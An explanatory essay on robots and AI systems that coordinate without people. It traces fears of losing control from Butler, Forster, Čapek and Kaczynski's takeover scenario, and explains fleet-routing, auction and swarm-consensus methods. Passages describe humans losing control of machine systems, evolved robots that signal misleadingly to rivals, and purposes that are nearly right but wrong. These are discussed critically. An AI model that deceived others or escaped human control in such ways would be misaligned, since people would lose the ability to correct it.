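# Robots that coordinate with one another, and the worry that people become unnecessary

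## What is the worry, and who first voiced it?

Robots, trading programs and AI programs increasingly exchange messages, divide work and make deals without a person involved in each step. Coordination means that machines adjust their actions to one another's, through messages, a shared plan or observation. For more than 160 years, writers have worried, broadly, that machines able to manage among themselves will stop needing the people who built them and then stop serving them. Different writers hold different parts of this worry.

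Robots in an automated warehouse can coordinate at night with nobody in the building. They slide under shelving units, lift them and carry them across a dark floor. Where two paths cross, one robot waits for the other to pass. A robot with a load for the upper storey calls the lift and rolls in when the doors open. Software called a fleet manager assigns the robots their tasks and routes.

Whether people are unnecessary there depends on their role. They are unnecessary as workers, except when a shelf jams, since nobody has to lift or carry. But people are still the controllers. They decided how fast the robots may drive and which orders count as urgent, and an engineer at home can halt the whole fleet from a laptop. People are also the beneficiaries, because customers get the parcels they ordered and the owners get the profit.

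People can lose any one of these roles while keeping the other two. The warehouse has no workers overnight but still has its controllers and customers. When a courier takes every address and turn from an app, software directs the work, but a person still does the carrying, for other people. At a sanctuary for retired horses, people do the work and run the place, but the work is for the horses. Nobody finds this alarming, because people chose the purpose and could choose another. It would be alarming if a system served something other than people and no person had chosen that or could change it.

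Whether the warehouse needs people also depends on how long it has to run. It can do without them for a night, but over a year batteries would wear out and somebody would have to place the orders.

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves or handles things under the direction of a program. Automation is broader and covers any use of a machine to do a task that a person would otherwise do, so it includes payroll software as well as robot arms. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a task over many steps, with tools such as a browser or a command line. It usually has no body.

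Engineers describe a person's role by its relation to a loop of decision and action. A person in the loop approves each step, a person on the loop watches and can step in, and a person out of the loop does neither. The engineer with the laptop is on the loop while she watches her screen and out of it once she falls asleep. She still controls the robots while she sleeps because her rules still bind them, just as someone who sets a thermostat and leaves the house still controls the heating. A person can therefore be out of the loop and still be in control, and much of the alarm about unattended machines comes from confusing being out of the loop with having lost control.

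### Losing control while the work goes on

The oldest text on this worry is *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, signed it "Cellarius". Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* was less than four years old, and Butler applied its reasoning to machines. His tone is earnest, but the letter is hard to read as entirely serious.

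Butler argued that machines descend from one another much as species do, from the lever to the engines of a great steamship. The pocket watch, for example, descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. In his account, people keep and improve the machines that serve them, so usefulness to people plays the role that natural selection plays among animals. He also argued that people were giving machines more power to regulate themselves every year, and he expected that power to become for machines what intellect is for humans. He concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

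Butler wrote in his 1863 letter that he had often heard people debate which creature would succeed humankind, and he added his own answer, which was machines. A blog post that borrows the letter's title, *darwin among the machines*, calls it the first text its writer knows of that treats technical progress as building our own evolutionary successors. This doesn't prove that Butler was first, but it makes 1863 a reasonable place to start.

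Butler feared that people would lose control to machines and stand to them as the horse and the dog stand to people. He even expected the machines to treat people kindly, because it would be in their interest. He did not think that people would become unnecessary as workers, since machines would still depend on them for feeding, repair, and above all the production of new machines. If humankind died out, he thought, the machines would be as badly off as the people of Great Britain would be if all their animals died and nothing could reach them from abroad, or even worse. He already saw more and more men spending their lives tending machinery.

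Butler's letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. If readers reply that this is impossible, he wrote, they prove that their servitude has already begun. But dependence alone doesn't amount to servitude. A city cannot do without its sewers, yet the sewers don't govern it. People who depend on a machine do lose one means of control, because they can no longer switch it off and walk away, but their dependence doesn't settle who decides how it runs.

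Butler's newspaper letter grew into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), and he recorded in a later preface that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. In the chapters on machines, the people of an imaginary country have more or less followed the letter's advice. They destroyed their advanced machinery after a scholar argued that it would supplant them. As in the letter, the fear is about whether people or machines will rule.

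*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) has no intelligent machine, and in some ways that brings it closer to the systems people live with now. In the story, people live underground, each alone in a small room where buttons summon food, music, a bath, a bed or a doctor. The Machine that supplies all this has no ambitions. People lose control of it because those who understood the whole have died, and their successors have each mastered a portion of the directions they left. The better anyone knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's. The narrator says that people served the Machine "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence".

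Much of the story's force comes from its administrative detail. Beds are the same size everywhere because a second size would require vast alterations to the Machine. Empty air-ships keep flying on schedule because continuing the service is easier than stopping it. When Vashti, a lecturer, hears faults in her music, she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She then threatens to complain to the Central Committee, but learns that it accepts no personal complaints and that complaints about the repair committee must go through that same committee. People grumble about mouldy fruit and foul bath water, then get used to them. When the beds fail to appear, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs repair. Communication fails next, then light and air.

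The people in Forster's story lose control of the Machine long before anything visibly goes wrong. It continues to serve them, a little worse each year, until it breaks at the end. The empty air-ships are the only case of a service that continues after people stop using it, and nobody had to intend that. As a forecast, the story assumes a lot, including a single system for the whole world, no other society within reach to fall back on, and nobody responsible for understanding how the system's parts fit together. But people could lose control in this way under much simpler conditions, with specialists retiring and a complaints procedure that refers complaints back to itself.

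### Losing the work first

The worry about unemployment, which most people would now name first, entered the tradition with the word "robot". Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word, from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour. His robots fit the economic worry very well, though they would not quite fit the modern definition of a robot, because they are artificial people made of a flesh-like substance that is mixed in vats, and they are assembled in a factory on an island.

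In Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's English version of *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the managers of a robot factory explain the business to a visitor, Helena Glory. They say one robot replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to run. It sells for 150 dollars, clothes included, down from 10,000 fifteen years earlier. Any factory that does not buy robots will go under. Alquist, the company's builder, says that every worker in the world will be unemployed. Domin, the general manager, agrees, and that is his aim. He predicts that within ten years goods will be practically free, nobody will have to labour, and people will live only to perfect themselves.

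Domin claims that people can become unnecessary as workers yet remain masters and beneficiaries. Ten years later in the play, the robots revolt and kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he is a worker. This does not clearly refute Domin, because the revolt has several causes. The head of the factory's physiology department had secretly altered the formula at Helena's request to make a few hundred robots more like human beings, and these robots became the ringleaders. Governments had also been using robots as soldiers, and robots far outnumbered people. Cheap labour explains their numbers, and perhaps their use as soldiers, but their rebellious temperament comes from the separate decision to alter the formula. People in the play lose control after arming a very large workforce and then changing its character, so Čapek did not show that they lose it because machines have taken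 their work.

The robots also turn out to need people after all. Their bodies wear out, the formula for making new ones is lost, and the one man they kept alive was the wrong specialist. Butler had named the same exception sixty years before: machines would depend on humans until they could reproduce by themselves. (English audiences met a softened play. Selver merged two robot characters and considerably toned down the ending, according to an online guide to the work, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.)

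By 2000 the worry had reached the people who build computers. That year Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) in the magazine *Wired*. The essay, whose title has become shorthand for the whole subject, sets out three arguments, only one of which is Joy's own.

The best-known version of the worry comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years. Bill Joy found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski supposed that machines can do everything better than people, so people do none of the work, and he described two possible outcomes. In one, the machines make the decisions. People hand over one decision after another because machine-made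 decisions bring better results, though they never choose to surrender power and the machines never seize it. Eventually people can no longer understand how to run the system, and switching it off would amount to suicide. In the other, a tiny elite keeps control and everyone else is superfluous. The elite might kill the rest, let them dwindle, or keep them comfortable and occupied with hobbies, which would give them the status of domestic animals.

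Kaczynski's first possibility is Forster's drift with a motive added. At every step the people in it get better results than before, so it is a story of harm only if the results turn bad after people can no longer correct them. The passage does not argue that they will. The second possibility shows that the word "people" is too broad, because a system can be controlled by some humans and benefit some humans while having no use for nearly everyone.

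The argument that robot industries could leave people unable to afford to live comes from Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. In a completely free market, he wrote, these industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and would drive prices beyond human reach. This could happen without anyone wishing people harm. Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America, which died out when competitors from the north crossed the new land bridge at Panama. He also raised the main objection himself. No market is completely free, and governments collect taxes, so they could support people in style on the output of robots, perhaps for a long while. Whether governments would still work for people depends more on institutions than on robots.

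Joy's own fear was self-replication. A bomb explodes only once, but a robot, an engineered organism or a microscopic machine that copies itself could become many and get out of control. This could happen through an accident or an attack, without unemployment or any cooperation among machines. Joy thought a breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that would build almost anything from molecules, was quite likely within 20 years, but it had not happened by 2020. He also predicted enough computing power for an intelligent robot by 2030, a date still to come.

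In his essay, Joy reported a reply from Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. That is probably true, but it is little comfort to anyone who has read Forster, whose characters get used to almost everything. In a published response, Brown and Duguid compared Joy's warning with predictions from the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear reactor in every home and pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse. The comparison is a fair caution against predicting catastrophe from technology that is still being designed. But it does not address any particular mechanism, and Moravec's argument about prices, for example, has to be judged on its economics.

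### Machines that talk to machines

None of these writers paid much attention to coordination between machines. The Machine is one system, Čapek's robots take orders until they rebel, and Kaczynski didn't specify how his "vast, highly organized systems" are organised. The idea that coordination between machines might itself displace people comes from more recent writing, some of it optimistic.

In *Machines are taking control of the world, so why stop them?*, an essay for the technology site The Next Web, Borowicz (2014) argued that people should want machines to settle things among themselves, because so many devices now exchange so much data that no person could manage them one by one. A car, for example, may have to deal every second with traffic lights, road sensors and other cars. People would still make the most important decisions, and layers of machines below them would make the rest.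 In the terms used here, people would no longer be step-by-step controllers, but they would remain controllers of last resort and beneficiaries. Borowicz worried less about clever machines than about stupid ones, such as a Bank of America customer-service bot on Twitter that fell into a senseless conversation with two other bots.

He then listed three difficulties, which weaken his picture more than he acknowledged. First, a fault beneath layers of interfaces that only machines use may be very hard to find. Second, when a patient is harmed, the cause might lie in the heart monitor, the hospital's data centre, the link between them or a careless member of staff, and it may be impossible to say who is to blame. Third, machines do not share human values such as mercy. If nobody can find the fault or say who was responsible for it, the person at the top of the structure has about as much control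 over it as Forster's Central Committee had over the Machine.

*Machine anthropology or will robots talk about us behind our back?*, an essay in the first issue of the *Journal of Future Robot Life*, discusses the case that did most to make communication between machines sound sinister. In 2017 news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots that had begun to talk in their own language. The bots were training to negotiate, and they had slipped into a shorthand because their programmers had not rewarded them for keeping to ordinary language. They did nothing outside their task, and nobody's job was at stake. The essay traces the public's anxiety to the bots' apparent autonomy and their use of a language closed to people. Both concern control, and specifically the ability to follow what is going on, which people need before they can object to it. The essay also imagines networks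 of machines that form their own account of humanity and act on it, and it treats the profiles built by advertisers' software as a small beginning. It acknowledges that this is speculation.

### The worry as a chain of claims

The full worry, the one in which machines that cooperate end up with no use for anybody, joins these fears in a sequence. Stated as claims that evidence could count for or against, it runs:

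1. **Machines coordinate unaided.** Groups of robots or programs divide work, settle conflicts and recover from faults with no person directing each step. The test is how often people have to step in, and how long the system lasts when they do not.
2. **Machines stop needing people.** They do the work, and they also repair, supply and build one another, so that a withdrawal of human labour would not stop them. Butler thought this remote, and Čapek's robots never managed it.
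3. **People lose control.** No person can follow, correct or halt the system at a cost that anyone would be willing to pay.
4. **The system stops serving people.** It keeps running and keeps using up resources whether or not any person gains by it.

Each step from one of these claims to the next needs its own argument. Coordination alone does not make robots independent of people, because learning to give way to one another in a warehouse aisle does not teach them to make a battery. Machines could also take over the work and leave people in charge, as Domin promised, since an owner can still control a factory that has no staff. Even machines that no one understands may keep supporting people, as Forster's Machine did when it fed and housed them for years after the last person who understood it had died.

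People could also lose control of machines before machines stop needing them. Butler imagined this happening while stokers still fed the furnaces, so proving that machines need human labour would not answer his version of the worry.

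## How do robots coordinate without a person directing each step?

Of the four claims in that chain, the first, that machines coordinate unaided, is the easiest to check because warehouse robots already do a good deal of this. Systems differ in where decisions come from. A central program can decide for all the robots, or the robots can bid against one another for jobs. A swarm can reach agreement without a central count of votes. One manufacturer says two robots can also coordinate by watching each other and adjusting.

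Some of these fleets are very large. In July 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and that its robots worked in more than 300 buildings. That averages roughly 3,300 robots per building, which is the more relevant number here because robots only have to coordinate with others in the same building. Amazon also introduced DeepFleet, an AI model that helps direct robot traffic, and said it would cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. DHL Group, the logistics company, reported having more than 7,500 robots in May 2025. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't include how often a person has to free a stuck robot.

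### Who takes which job

A fleet manager has to decide which robot does what before it can plan any routes. Take two robots and two shelves, with these distances between them:

| | Shelf 1 | Shelf 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 2 m | 3 m |
| Robot B | 3 m | 9 m |

The obvious rule of matching the nearest pair first, then dealing with whatever is left, can make the robots drive farther than necessary. Robot A is 2 m from shelf 1, the shortest distance in the table, so the rule sends A there. B must then drive 9 m to shelf 2, for a total of 11 m. If A instead drives 3 m to shelf 2, B drives 3 m to shelf 1, and the total is 6 m.

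With two robots, anyone can compare both plans by hand. With ten robots and ten shelves there are 3,628,800 plans, and with twenty of each there are more than two billion billion. *The Hungarian Method for the Assignment Problem* (Kuhn, 1955) describes a procedure that always finds the best plan without checking every one. In later versions, the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of robots, so doubling the fleet makes the calculation take about eight times as long.

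People chose to have the program compare plans by distance, which is sensible because distance roughly tracks time and battery charge. But the 6 m plan might send B across an aisle where a worker is kneeling to pick up a dropped box, and the program would still choose it because the table doesn't account for her safety. Someone has to add it, for example as a penalty of *w* metres for that crossing. The plan's total then becomes 6 + *w*, and the program switches to the 11 m plan once *w* is more than 5. So an engineer has to decide how many extra metres the robots should travel to avoid a risk to a person, or forbid the crossing.

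Workers' walking distance also counts only if someone includes it in the cost function. Without it, a plan that saves the robots 5 m may send a human picker to the far end of the building. The mathematics allows walking to be included, but it is easy to leave out because robots, unlike workers, report their distances automatically.

### Booking the floor

Once each robot has a destination it needs a route, and the routes must not collide. Planning every route jointly is hopeless for a large fleet: ten robots on a floor of only 100 squares can stand in about 6 × 10¹⁹ different arrangements. Many programs therefore plan for one robot at a time and keep a record of what they have promised. Silver (2005), in *Cooperative Pathfinding*, described a widely used form of that record, the reservation table. It works roughly like this:

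1. The program divides the floor into squares and time into short steps.
2. It finds the best route for the first robot and books each square on it for the step at which the robot will be there.
3. It plans the second robot's route around those bookings. If the first robot holds a square at step 4 and leaves it at step 5, the square is closed to the second robot at step 4 only. The second robot can drive round it or wait.
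4. It forbids swaps. Two robots that stand face to face could each book the other's square for the next step. No square would have two bookings, yet the robots would drive into each other.
5. It goes on until every robot has a route, and plans again as new jobs arrive.

Robots whose routes are planned early get direct paths, while a robot whose route is planned late can be blocked, even when some set of routes would have worked for every robot. Programs deal with this by changing the planning order and trying again, or by planning only a short way ahead and revising often.

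Real robots also run late. A wheel slips, or a person steps into the aisle, and the robot is then on a square that it was supposed to have left. One remedy is to keep the order of the bookings but drop the clock, so that B may enter a square only after A has left it, however long A takes. This prevents collisions at the price of queues: one robot with a dead battery in a busy aisle can hold up everything behind it until someone fetches it. (Researchers have proposed the same kind of booking for cars at road junctions.)

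### Bidding for jobs

A central program can assign work well only if it has data on where every robot is, how much charge it has left and what it can carry. In an auction, the robots keep that information themselves and use it to bid for tasks. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) set out the basic scheme for networks of computers. One machine announces a task, the others estimate what resources they would need to do it and send bids, and the announcer gives the task to the best bidder. Any machine can announce a task it wants done by another, so no single computer has to hold the whole plan.

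A simple auction can fail in the same way as the nearest-pair rule, because the total distance can depend on which shelf is auctioned first. Suppose that each robot can take one shelf and that shelf 1 comes up first. A bids 2 m, B bids 3 m, and A wins. B is left with shelf 2, which is 9 m away, so the total is 11 m. If shelf 2 comes up first, A wins it with a bid of 3 m against B's 9 m. B then takes shelf 1, and the total is 6 m.

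*The Auction Algorithm* (Bertsekas, 1988) describes a way to fix this with prices. The method offers all the tasks at once and raises the price of any task that more than one bidder wants. In the example, both robots start by bidding for shelf 1, so it acquires a surcharge. Once the surcharge passes 1 m, A's distance to shelf 1 plus the surcharge is more than the 3 m to shelf 2, so A switches. B would have kept bidding until the surcharge reached 6 m, because shelf 2 is so much farther away for it. This produces the 6 m plan without either robot needing to know the other's distances. If prices rise in small enough steps, the method always finds the best assignment.

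This coordination depends on truthful bids. A company that owns every robot can program them all to report their real distances. If the robots belonged to rival firms, each firm could gain by overstating its robots' distances to jobs it wanted to avoid, and the chosen plan might no longer be the one with the least travel.

### Two fleet managers on one floor

At a more basic level, robots from different makers working in the same warehouse have been able to exchange very little information. According to *ISO 21423 opens the door for multi-vendor robot fleets* (O'Shei, 2026), a site usually had to divide its floor into rigid zones or pay a specialist to connect the makers' separate fleet programs.

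MassRobotics, a robotics organisation in Boston, made an earlier attempt at a common format, forming a working group in 2020. Its standard let robots of different types share their status and some operating conventions, according to ZDNET's *Robot 'rosetta stone' will unify the bots*. An international standard, ISO 21423:2026, now sets common communication requirements for industrial mobile robots that share a site, whatever their brand or model. The Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body, announced the standard's publication at the start of November 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Une nouvelle norme ISO permet à des robots mobiles de fabricants différents* (2026).

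The standard lets robots report their position, speed, operating condition and availability for tasks. It also covers messages to automatic doors, lifts and the company's other software. This should remove a lot of custom engineering, because a robot that can call any lift doesn't need a separate arrangement for each make.

O'Shei, who works on AI and robotics, argues that the standard doesn't settle the harder part of coordination, which is the rules for whose path takes precedence and who yields when the floor is busy. If two fleet managers exchange positions and speeds but not the bookings in their reservation tables, each can see the other's robot approaching a narrow aisle but not whether the other has booked it. Both robots may stop and wait for each other, or both may go in.

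O'Shei is one practitioner writing within days of the announcement, and makers may cooperate more than he fears. But he proposes a good test, which is whether makers let outside robots negotiate routes with their traffic software or only let them broadcast where they are stuck. No message format can settle whose parcels should wait, and this matters commercially because the firm whose robots always give way will deliver more slowly.

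A site can also avoid the problem by putting all its robots under one fleet-management program. InOrbit.AI, which sells software for running mixed groups of robots, released an open-source program of this kind in September 2026, according to AZoRobotics' *OpenRobOps Brings Standard-Compliant Fleet Management to the Robotics Community* (2026). The company says it designed the program for large deployments. The robots' makers would still have to let another company's software control their robots.

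### Agreement with no manager

In swarm robotics, many simple robots work without a manager. Each robot exchanges messages with whichever others are nearby, and the group must agree on something, such as which of several chemical spills to contain first. A group led by Andreagiovanni Reina, a computer scientist at the University of Konstanz, compared two rules for reaching agreement in *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Communications* in 2026.

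In the basic version of the task, the robots must agree on whether a floor has more red tiles or more blue ones. Each robot stores one colour, which the researchers call its opinion, and half the swarm starts with red and half with blue. A robot wanders for about 100 seconds and estimates what fraction of the tiles it crosses match its stored colour. It then broadcasts that colour to its neighbours, for longer if the fraction was high. Robots storing the more common colour therefore spend more time broadcasting, and other robots are more likely to hear them. Each estimate is very noisy, but small differences add up over many exchanges.

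Under the direct-switching rule, a robot that reads a message with the other colour adopts that colour at once. Under cross-inhibition, the robot instead drops its own colour and stays silent for about 30 seconds, and only an uncommitted robot can take up a neighbour's colour. Cross-inhibition is based on how honeybees choose a new nest. According to AlphaGalileo's *Bee-inspired algorithm helps robot swarms reach consensus*, bees that support one site give stop signals to bees advertising another, which keeps the colony from staying divided.

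Both rules work when every message reflects what the other robots have found, but the study is mainly about what happens when some messages do not. A faulty robot may keep broadcasting one colour and ignore all replies, an attacker may alter messages on the way, or a robot may rely only on the tile under it and disregard its neighbours. Zakir and colleagues showed that all three have the same average effect on the swarm, so one number, η, can represent the share of updates that come from any of them.

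For direct switching, their equation simplifies to

da/dt = (1 − η)(r − s) · a(1 − a) + η(h − a)

Here *a* is the share of robots that hold red, *r* and *s* are the qualities of red and blue, and *h* is the share of stray information that favours red. The first part moves the swarm towards the better colour, but its strength depends on the difference between *r* and *s*, so it is weak when they are close. The second part moves *a* towards *h*, regardless of what the rest of the swarm has found. If the two colours are equally good, the first part is zero and the swarm settles at *a* = *h*. If stray information is also evenly split, half the robots hold red and half hold blue indefinitely.

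Cross-inhibition can break such a tie. If both colours have equal quality *q* and there is no stray information, the red camp's growth rate relative to its size in the researchers' equations is *q* × (uncommitted share − blue share), and the blue camp's is *q* × (uncommitted share − red share). The larger camp has the smaller share subtracted, so it grows faster relative to its size. A chance lead therefore widens until one colour has won.

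In simulations with 100 robots on a floor with 52% red tiles, direct switching gave a stable majority for red only when stray information made up no more than about 5% of updates. With 55% red tiles, the limit was about 10%. Cross-inhibition still produced a clear majority at about 17% if stray information changed a robot's colour directly, and at about 40% if it only made the robot uncommitted. The same trends appeared in 24 experiments with 50 Kilobots, which are small, cheap robots that move at a centimetre a second and can signal about ten centimetres. Small deviations probably came from robots getting trapped near the edge of the arena.

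Under cross-inhibition, a clear majority of the swarm sometimes settles firmly on the worse option, especially when the two options are similar. Direct switching is usually more accurate when there is no stray information, but a moderate amount of stray information can make cross-inhibition more accurate. Without it, the swarm has two stable outcomes, one of them wrong, and enough stray information removes the wrong one. Larger swarms also made fewer mistakes under cross-inhibition and took about as long to decide as small ones. That last result comes from a calculation that ignores robots bumping into one another, as real robots would.

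Zakir and colleagues recommend cross-inhibition for swarms that must act quickly with no person to intervene. They note that the indecision that direct switching produces can be valuable when the robots report to a human operator, because a split swarm is a sign that the choice is close or difficult. A designer who chooses cross-inhibition gets faster action but loses that sign.

The swarm was also less independent than the phrase "no central supervision" suggests. Kilobots cannot sense walls, so the floor, a grid of electronic cells, signalled to each robot when it came near the edge. The cells also sent each robot the colour beneath it by infrared and, in some tests, supplied the quality scores. People had decided in advance what the options were and what made one better.

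Swarms can also coordinate through their surroundings, without addressing messages to one another. Biologists call this stigmergy. Ants lay down scents, called pheromones, that other ants follow. In L. Mahadevan's laboratory at Harvard, robots use patterns of light. According to Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, each robot senses where the light gets stronger or weaker and leaves its own signals as it moves. The robots pick up and carry building blocks in response to the same cues, so one robot's work changes what the next one does.

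### Signals that nobody designed

People wrote the rules for the Harvard robots. In an older, much-cited experiment, robots also used light, but nobody had decided in advance what the light would mean. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, simulated colonies of ten wheeled robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close. Each robot could also switch on a blue light.

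A small artificial neural network controlled each robot's wheels and light, and artificial genes determined the network's settings. Robots gained points for time spent at the food and lost points for time at the poison. The researchers ran 100 colonies for 500 generations, each time copying the genes of high scorers with some mixing and random changes. They repeated this 20 times under each of four conditions. The conditions varied whether the robots in a colony were genetically alike or unrelated, and whether the researchers selected the best colonies or the best individual robots.

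Useful signalling evolved readily when the robots in a colony were alike and selection acted on whole colonies. Robots in some populations lit up near food, which attracted other robots, while those in other populations lit up near poison, which kept other robots away. Once one of these signalling codes was established, it tended to prevent a more efficient one from evolving. When unrelated robots competed as individuals, they evolved misleading signals. They lit up away from the food, which drew their rivals away from it, and the colony as a whole scored worse.

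The robots' networks had only a few dozen connections and could not represent what another robot believed, so the experiment is better evidence about incentives than about lying. The robots had the same bodies and lights in every condition. Whether they evolved helpful or misleading signals depended on which robots shared a colony and whose score counted, both of which the researchers had set.

*The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) found that competing robots also evolved to reveal less. They shone less light near food, though they never stopped altogether. Later research on invented signals largely replaced simulated evolution with neural network training, the approach behind the 2017 chatbots whose shorthand alarmed newspaper readers. Commercial fleets mostly rely instead on standards such as ISO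 21423, which fix the meaning of each message in advance, so an engineer can look it up when something goes wrong.

### Watching the partner

Robots that coordinate by watching one another would leave no messages to look up. Figure, an American company that builds humanoid robots, claims to have shown this kind of coordination. According to Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, two of its humanoids tidied a bedroom in under two minutes and made the bed together, without messages between them, a shared planner or a central coordinator. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robots Tidy a Bedroom, Hinting at Bigger Home Automation Leap* also presents this as the company's claim.

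According to Figure, both robots run the same trained neural network, Helix-02, which turns camera images into movements. Each robot grips the comforter from its own side of the bed. It has to predict what its partner will do from how the partner moves, and it revises that prediction tens of times a second as the fabric slides and folds. This is hard because a comforter has no fixed shape or natural dividing line, and every pull changes the task for the other robot. Figure showed two robots putting away groceries in February 2025, and the bedroom task adds walking, balancing and moving furniture.

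If the claim is accurate, the engineering is impressive, but the evidence is a video of a successful run, and Figure doesn't report the number of attempts or the failure rate. There are also simpler explanations than the robots reading each other's intent. Two copies of one network, trained on the same data, may have learned a routine in which one robot takes the left side, the other takes the right, and both lift at about the same moment. Each robot might also be responding mostly to the tug of the fabric and hardly at all to its partner's body.

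Simple trials could distinguish between these explanations. Someone could hide one robot from the other's cameras while leaving the bed in view, or have a robot stop halfway through a fold. A better trial would have a person who had never worked with the robot take the other side of the bed and make it in her own way.

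## What separates automation that serves people from a system not designed around them?

Figure's two humanoids may not need anyone to direct them, but they make a bed for a person to sleep in. Knowing how machines coordinate doesn't tell us whom they work for. Thinkers who took up that question have variously considered who uses a machine, the purpose people give it, the things it makes, and the job it leaves for a person.

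### Who uses the machine

Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information, argues in *Technology's In-Betweeness* (2013) that a technology always stands between a user and something it acts on. He sorts technologies by what is on each side. A first-order technology stands between a human user and nature, as a hat does between a person and the sunshine, or an axe between a person and wood. With a second-order technology, a person acts on another technology. A screwdriver turns a screw, a key opens a lock, and a car runs on a paved road. Floridi thinks the engine is probably the most important second-order technology, because it supplies energy to other machines.

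In third-order technology, the user is a machine too. Floridi's examples include barcodes that people aren't meant to read, driverless cars, heating that adapts to a household's habits, and high-frequency trading, where only computers are fast enough to take part.

The order depends on the use, so one object can have all three. Scissors are first-order when a person cuts a rose with them, second-order when a person cuts paper, and third-order when a factory robot cuts cloth. The same warehouse lift changes order when a robot calls it instead of a person. Floridi sees no need for a fourth order, because any longer chain, such as a fleet manager that directs a robot that calls a lift, breaks down into sets of three.

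Floridi writes that once computers can process data and run themselves, "the human user may be considered as redundant". A world of mechanical engines would stop after the last person left, but he thinks we can already conceive of a computational system that needs no people to exist and grow. He mentions projects for 3D printers that would assemble themselves and build a colony from lunar materials.

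The claim that machines can use information without a person reading it is much safer than the claim that a system could exist and grow without people. Shop tills already read barcodes without a person reading them. A system that grew without people would also have to mine raw materials, repair its machines and make its own chips, and being able to imagine such a system is weak evidence that anyone could build it.

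According to Floridi, people outside the loop can still enjoy these technologies or rely on them, perhaps without knowing it. He compares their position to living in a grand house where servants or slaves used separate stairs and corridors to keep it running out of sight. He also reports the fear that people will depend on technologies that do not depend on them, but he leaves the matter open.

The comparison is useful but incomplete. The back stairs benefited the family, even though nobody built them for the family's comfort. But the family could also ring a bell and have dinner served earlier, and Floridi's three orders don't address whether people have that kind of control over the systems that serve them.

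### A purpose that is nearly right

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was more worried about the instructions machines are given. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he set out partly to defend Samuel Butler. Wiener wrote that people had dismissed Butler's predictions because they assumed that a machine can produce only what someone put into it, and so people could always step in and change what it did.

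His counterexample was a program that played checkers. Its programmer chose which features of a position it should weigh, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and the program adjusted the weights by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such programs could beat their programmers. So a programmer could know every rule in the program and still fail to foresee its moves.

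Wiener accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but he thought they may understand it too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximize output. The owner goes bankrupt, with more bottles than he can sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

If the factory makes *s* more bottles a day than anyone will buy, and the owner takes *d* days to find out, he ends up with *s* × *d* unsold bottles. At 10,000 surplus bottles a day and a delay of 180 days, that is 1.8 million. A faster factory raises *s* and one that is harder to follow raises *d*, but a better off switch changes neither. Wiener compared the owner's position to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but send back no information about where his limbs are, so he cannot stand up.

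Wiener blamed speed for much of this, but speed explains the bottle factory poorly. The owner had six months, and a weekly stock report would have saved him. Speed matters more in Wiener's other example, a car that may hit a wall before its driver can react. A report wouldn't help there, so people have to get the instructions right beforehand.

Giving a machine the right purpose is hard because it can follow an instruction exactly and still do harm. Wiener retold *The Monkey's Paw*, W. W. Jacobs's story about a man who wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. He also warned that a machine trained on war games might win on points even as the country was lost, if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. He wrote that people should be sure they have given the machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful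 imitation of it".

Wiener applied this warning only to machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once they have started. Where people can interfere, a nearly right purpose may be good enough. If a lift is badly programmed, for example, passengers wait a few extra minutes and the building manager calls someone to fix it.

### The things that machines make

In *The Human Condition* (1958), the German-born political philosopher Hannah Arendt complained that discussion of technology had concentrated too much on whether machines do people good or harm. She thought this left out the things that machines make.

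Her argument depends on a distinction between labour and work. Labour keeps people alive and produces things they consume almost at once, such as bread. Work makes things that last, such as tables and houses. Together these lasting things form what she calls the world, a home that outlasts the people who live in it. In her account, people invented tools mainly to build this world, and only secondarily to make life easier.

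She thought a hand tool remains the servant of the hand, while a machine requires the worker to fit his body's rhythm to its movements. But she did not think this made people the slaves of machines, since the adjustment lasts only as long as the work. She preferred to ask "whether machines still serve the world and its things" or have begun to rule and even destroy them.

She worried that automation would lead manufacturers to design products to suit the machine. A chair would still be something to sit on, but its shape would depend on what the machine could make rather than on human standards of usefulness and beauty. Forster's beds, all one size to suit the Machine, are an early example from fiction.

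Arendt concedes that automation might supply the necessities of life as reliably as nature does, and without limit, while destroying the world that people had built. People would still be fed and housed, but among things that nobody had shaped for human reasons.

This is a real loss, but hard to measure, and Arendt probably makes the distinction too sharp. Someone who buys a plain, cheap chair because she would rather spend the money on a holiday is also applying a human standard, and the manufacturer uses her purchase to decide what to make next. Arendt's complaint is stronger where buyers have no alternative, or where no one still knows how to make the other kind of chair.

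### The conductor's job

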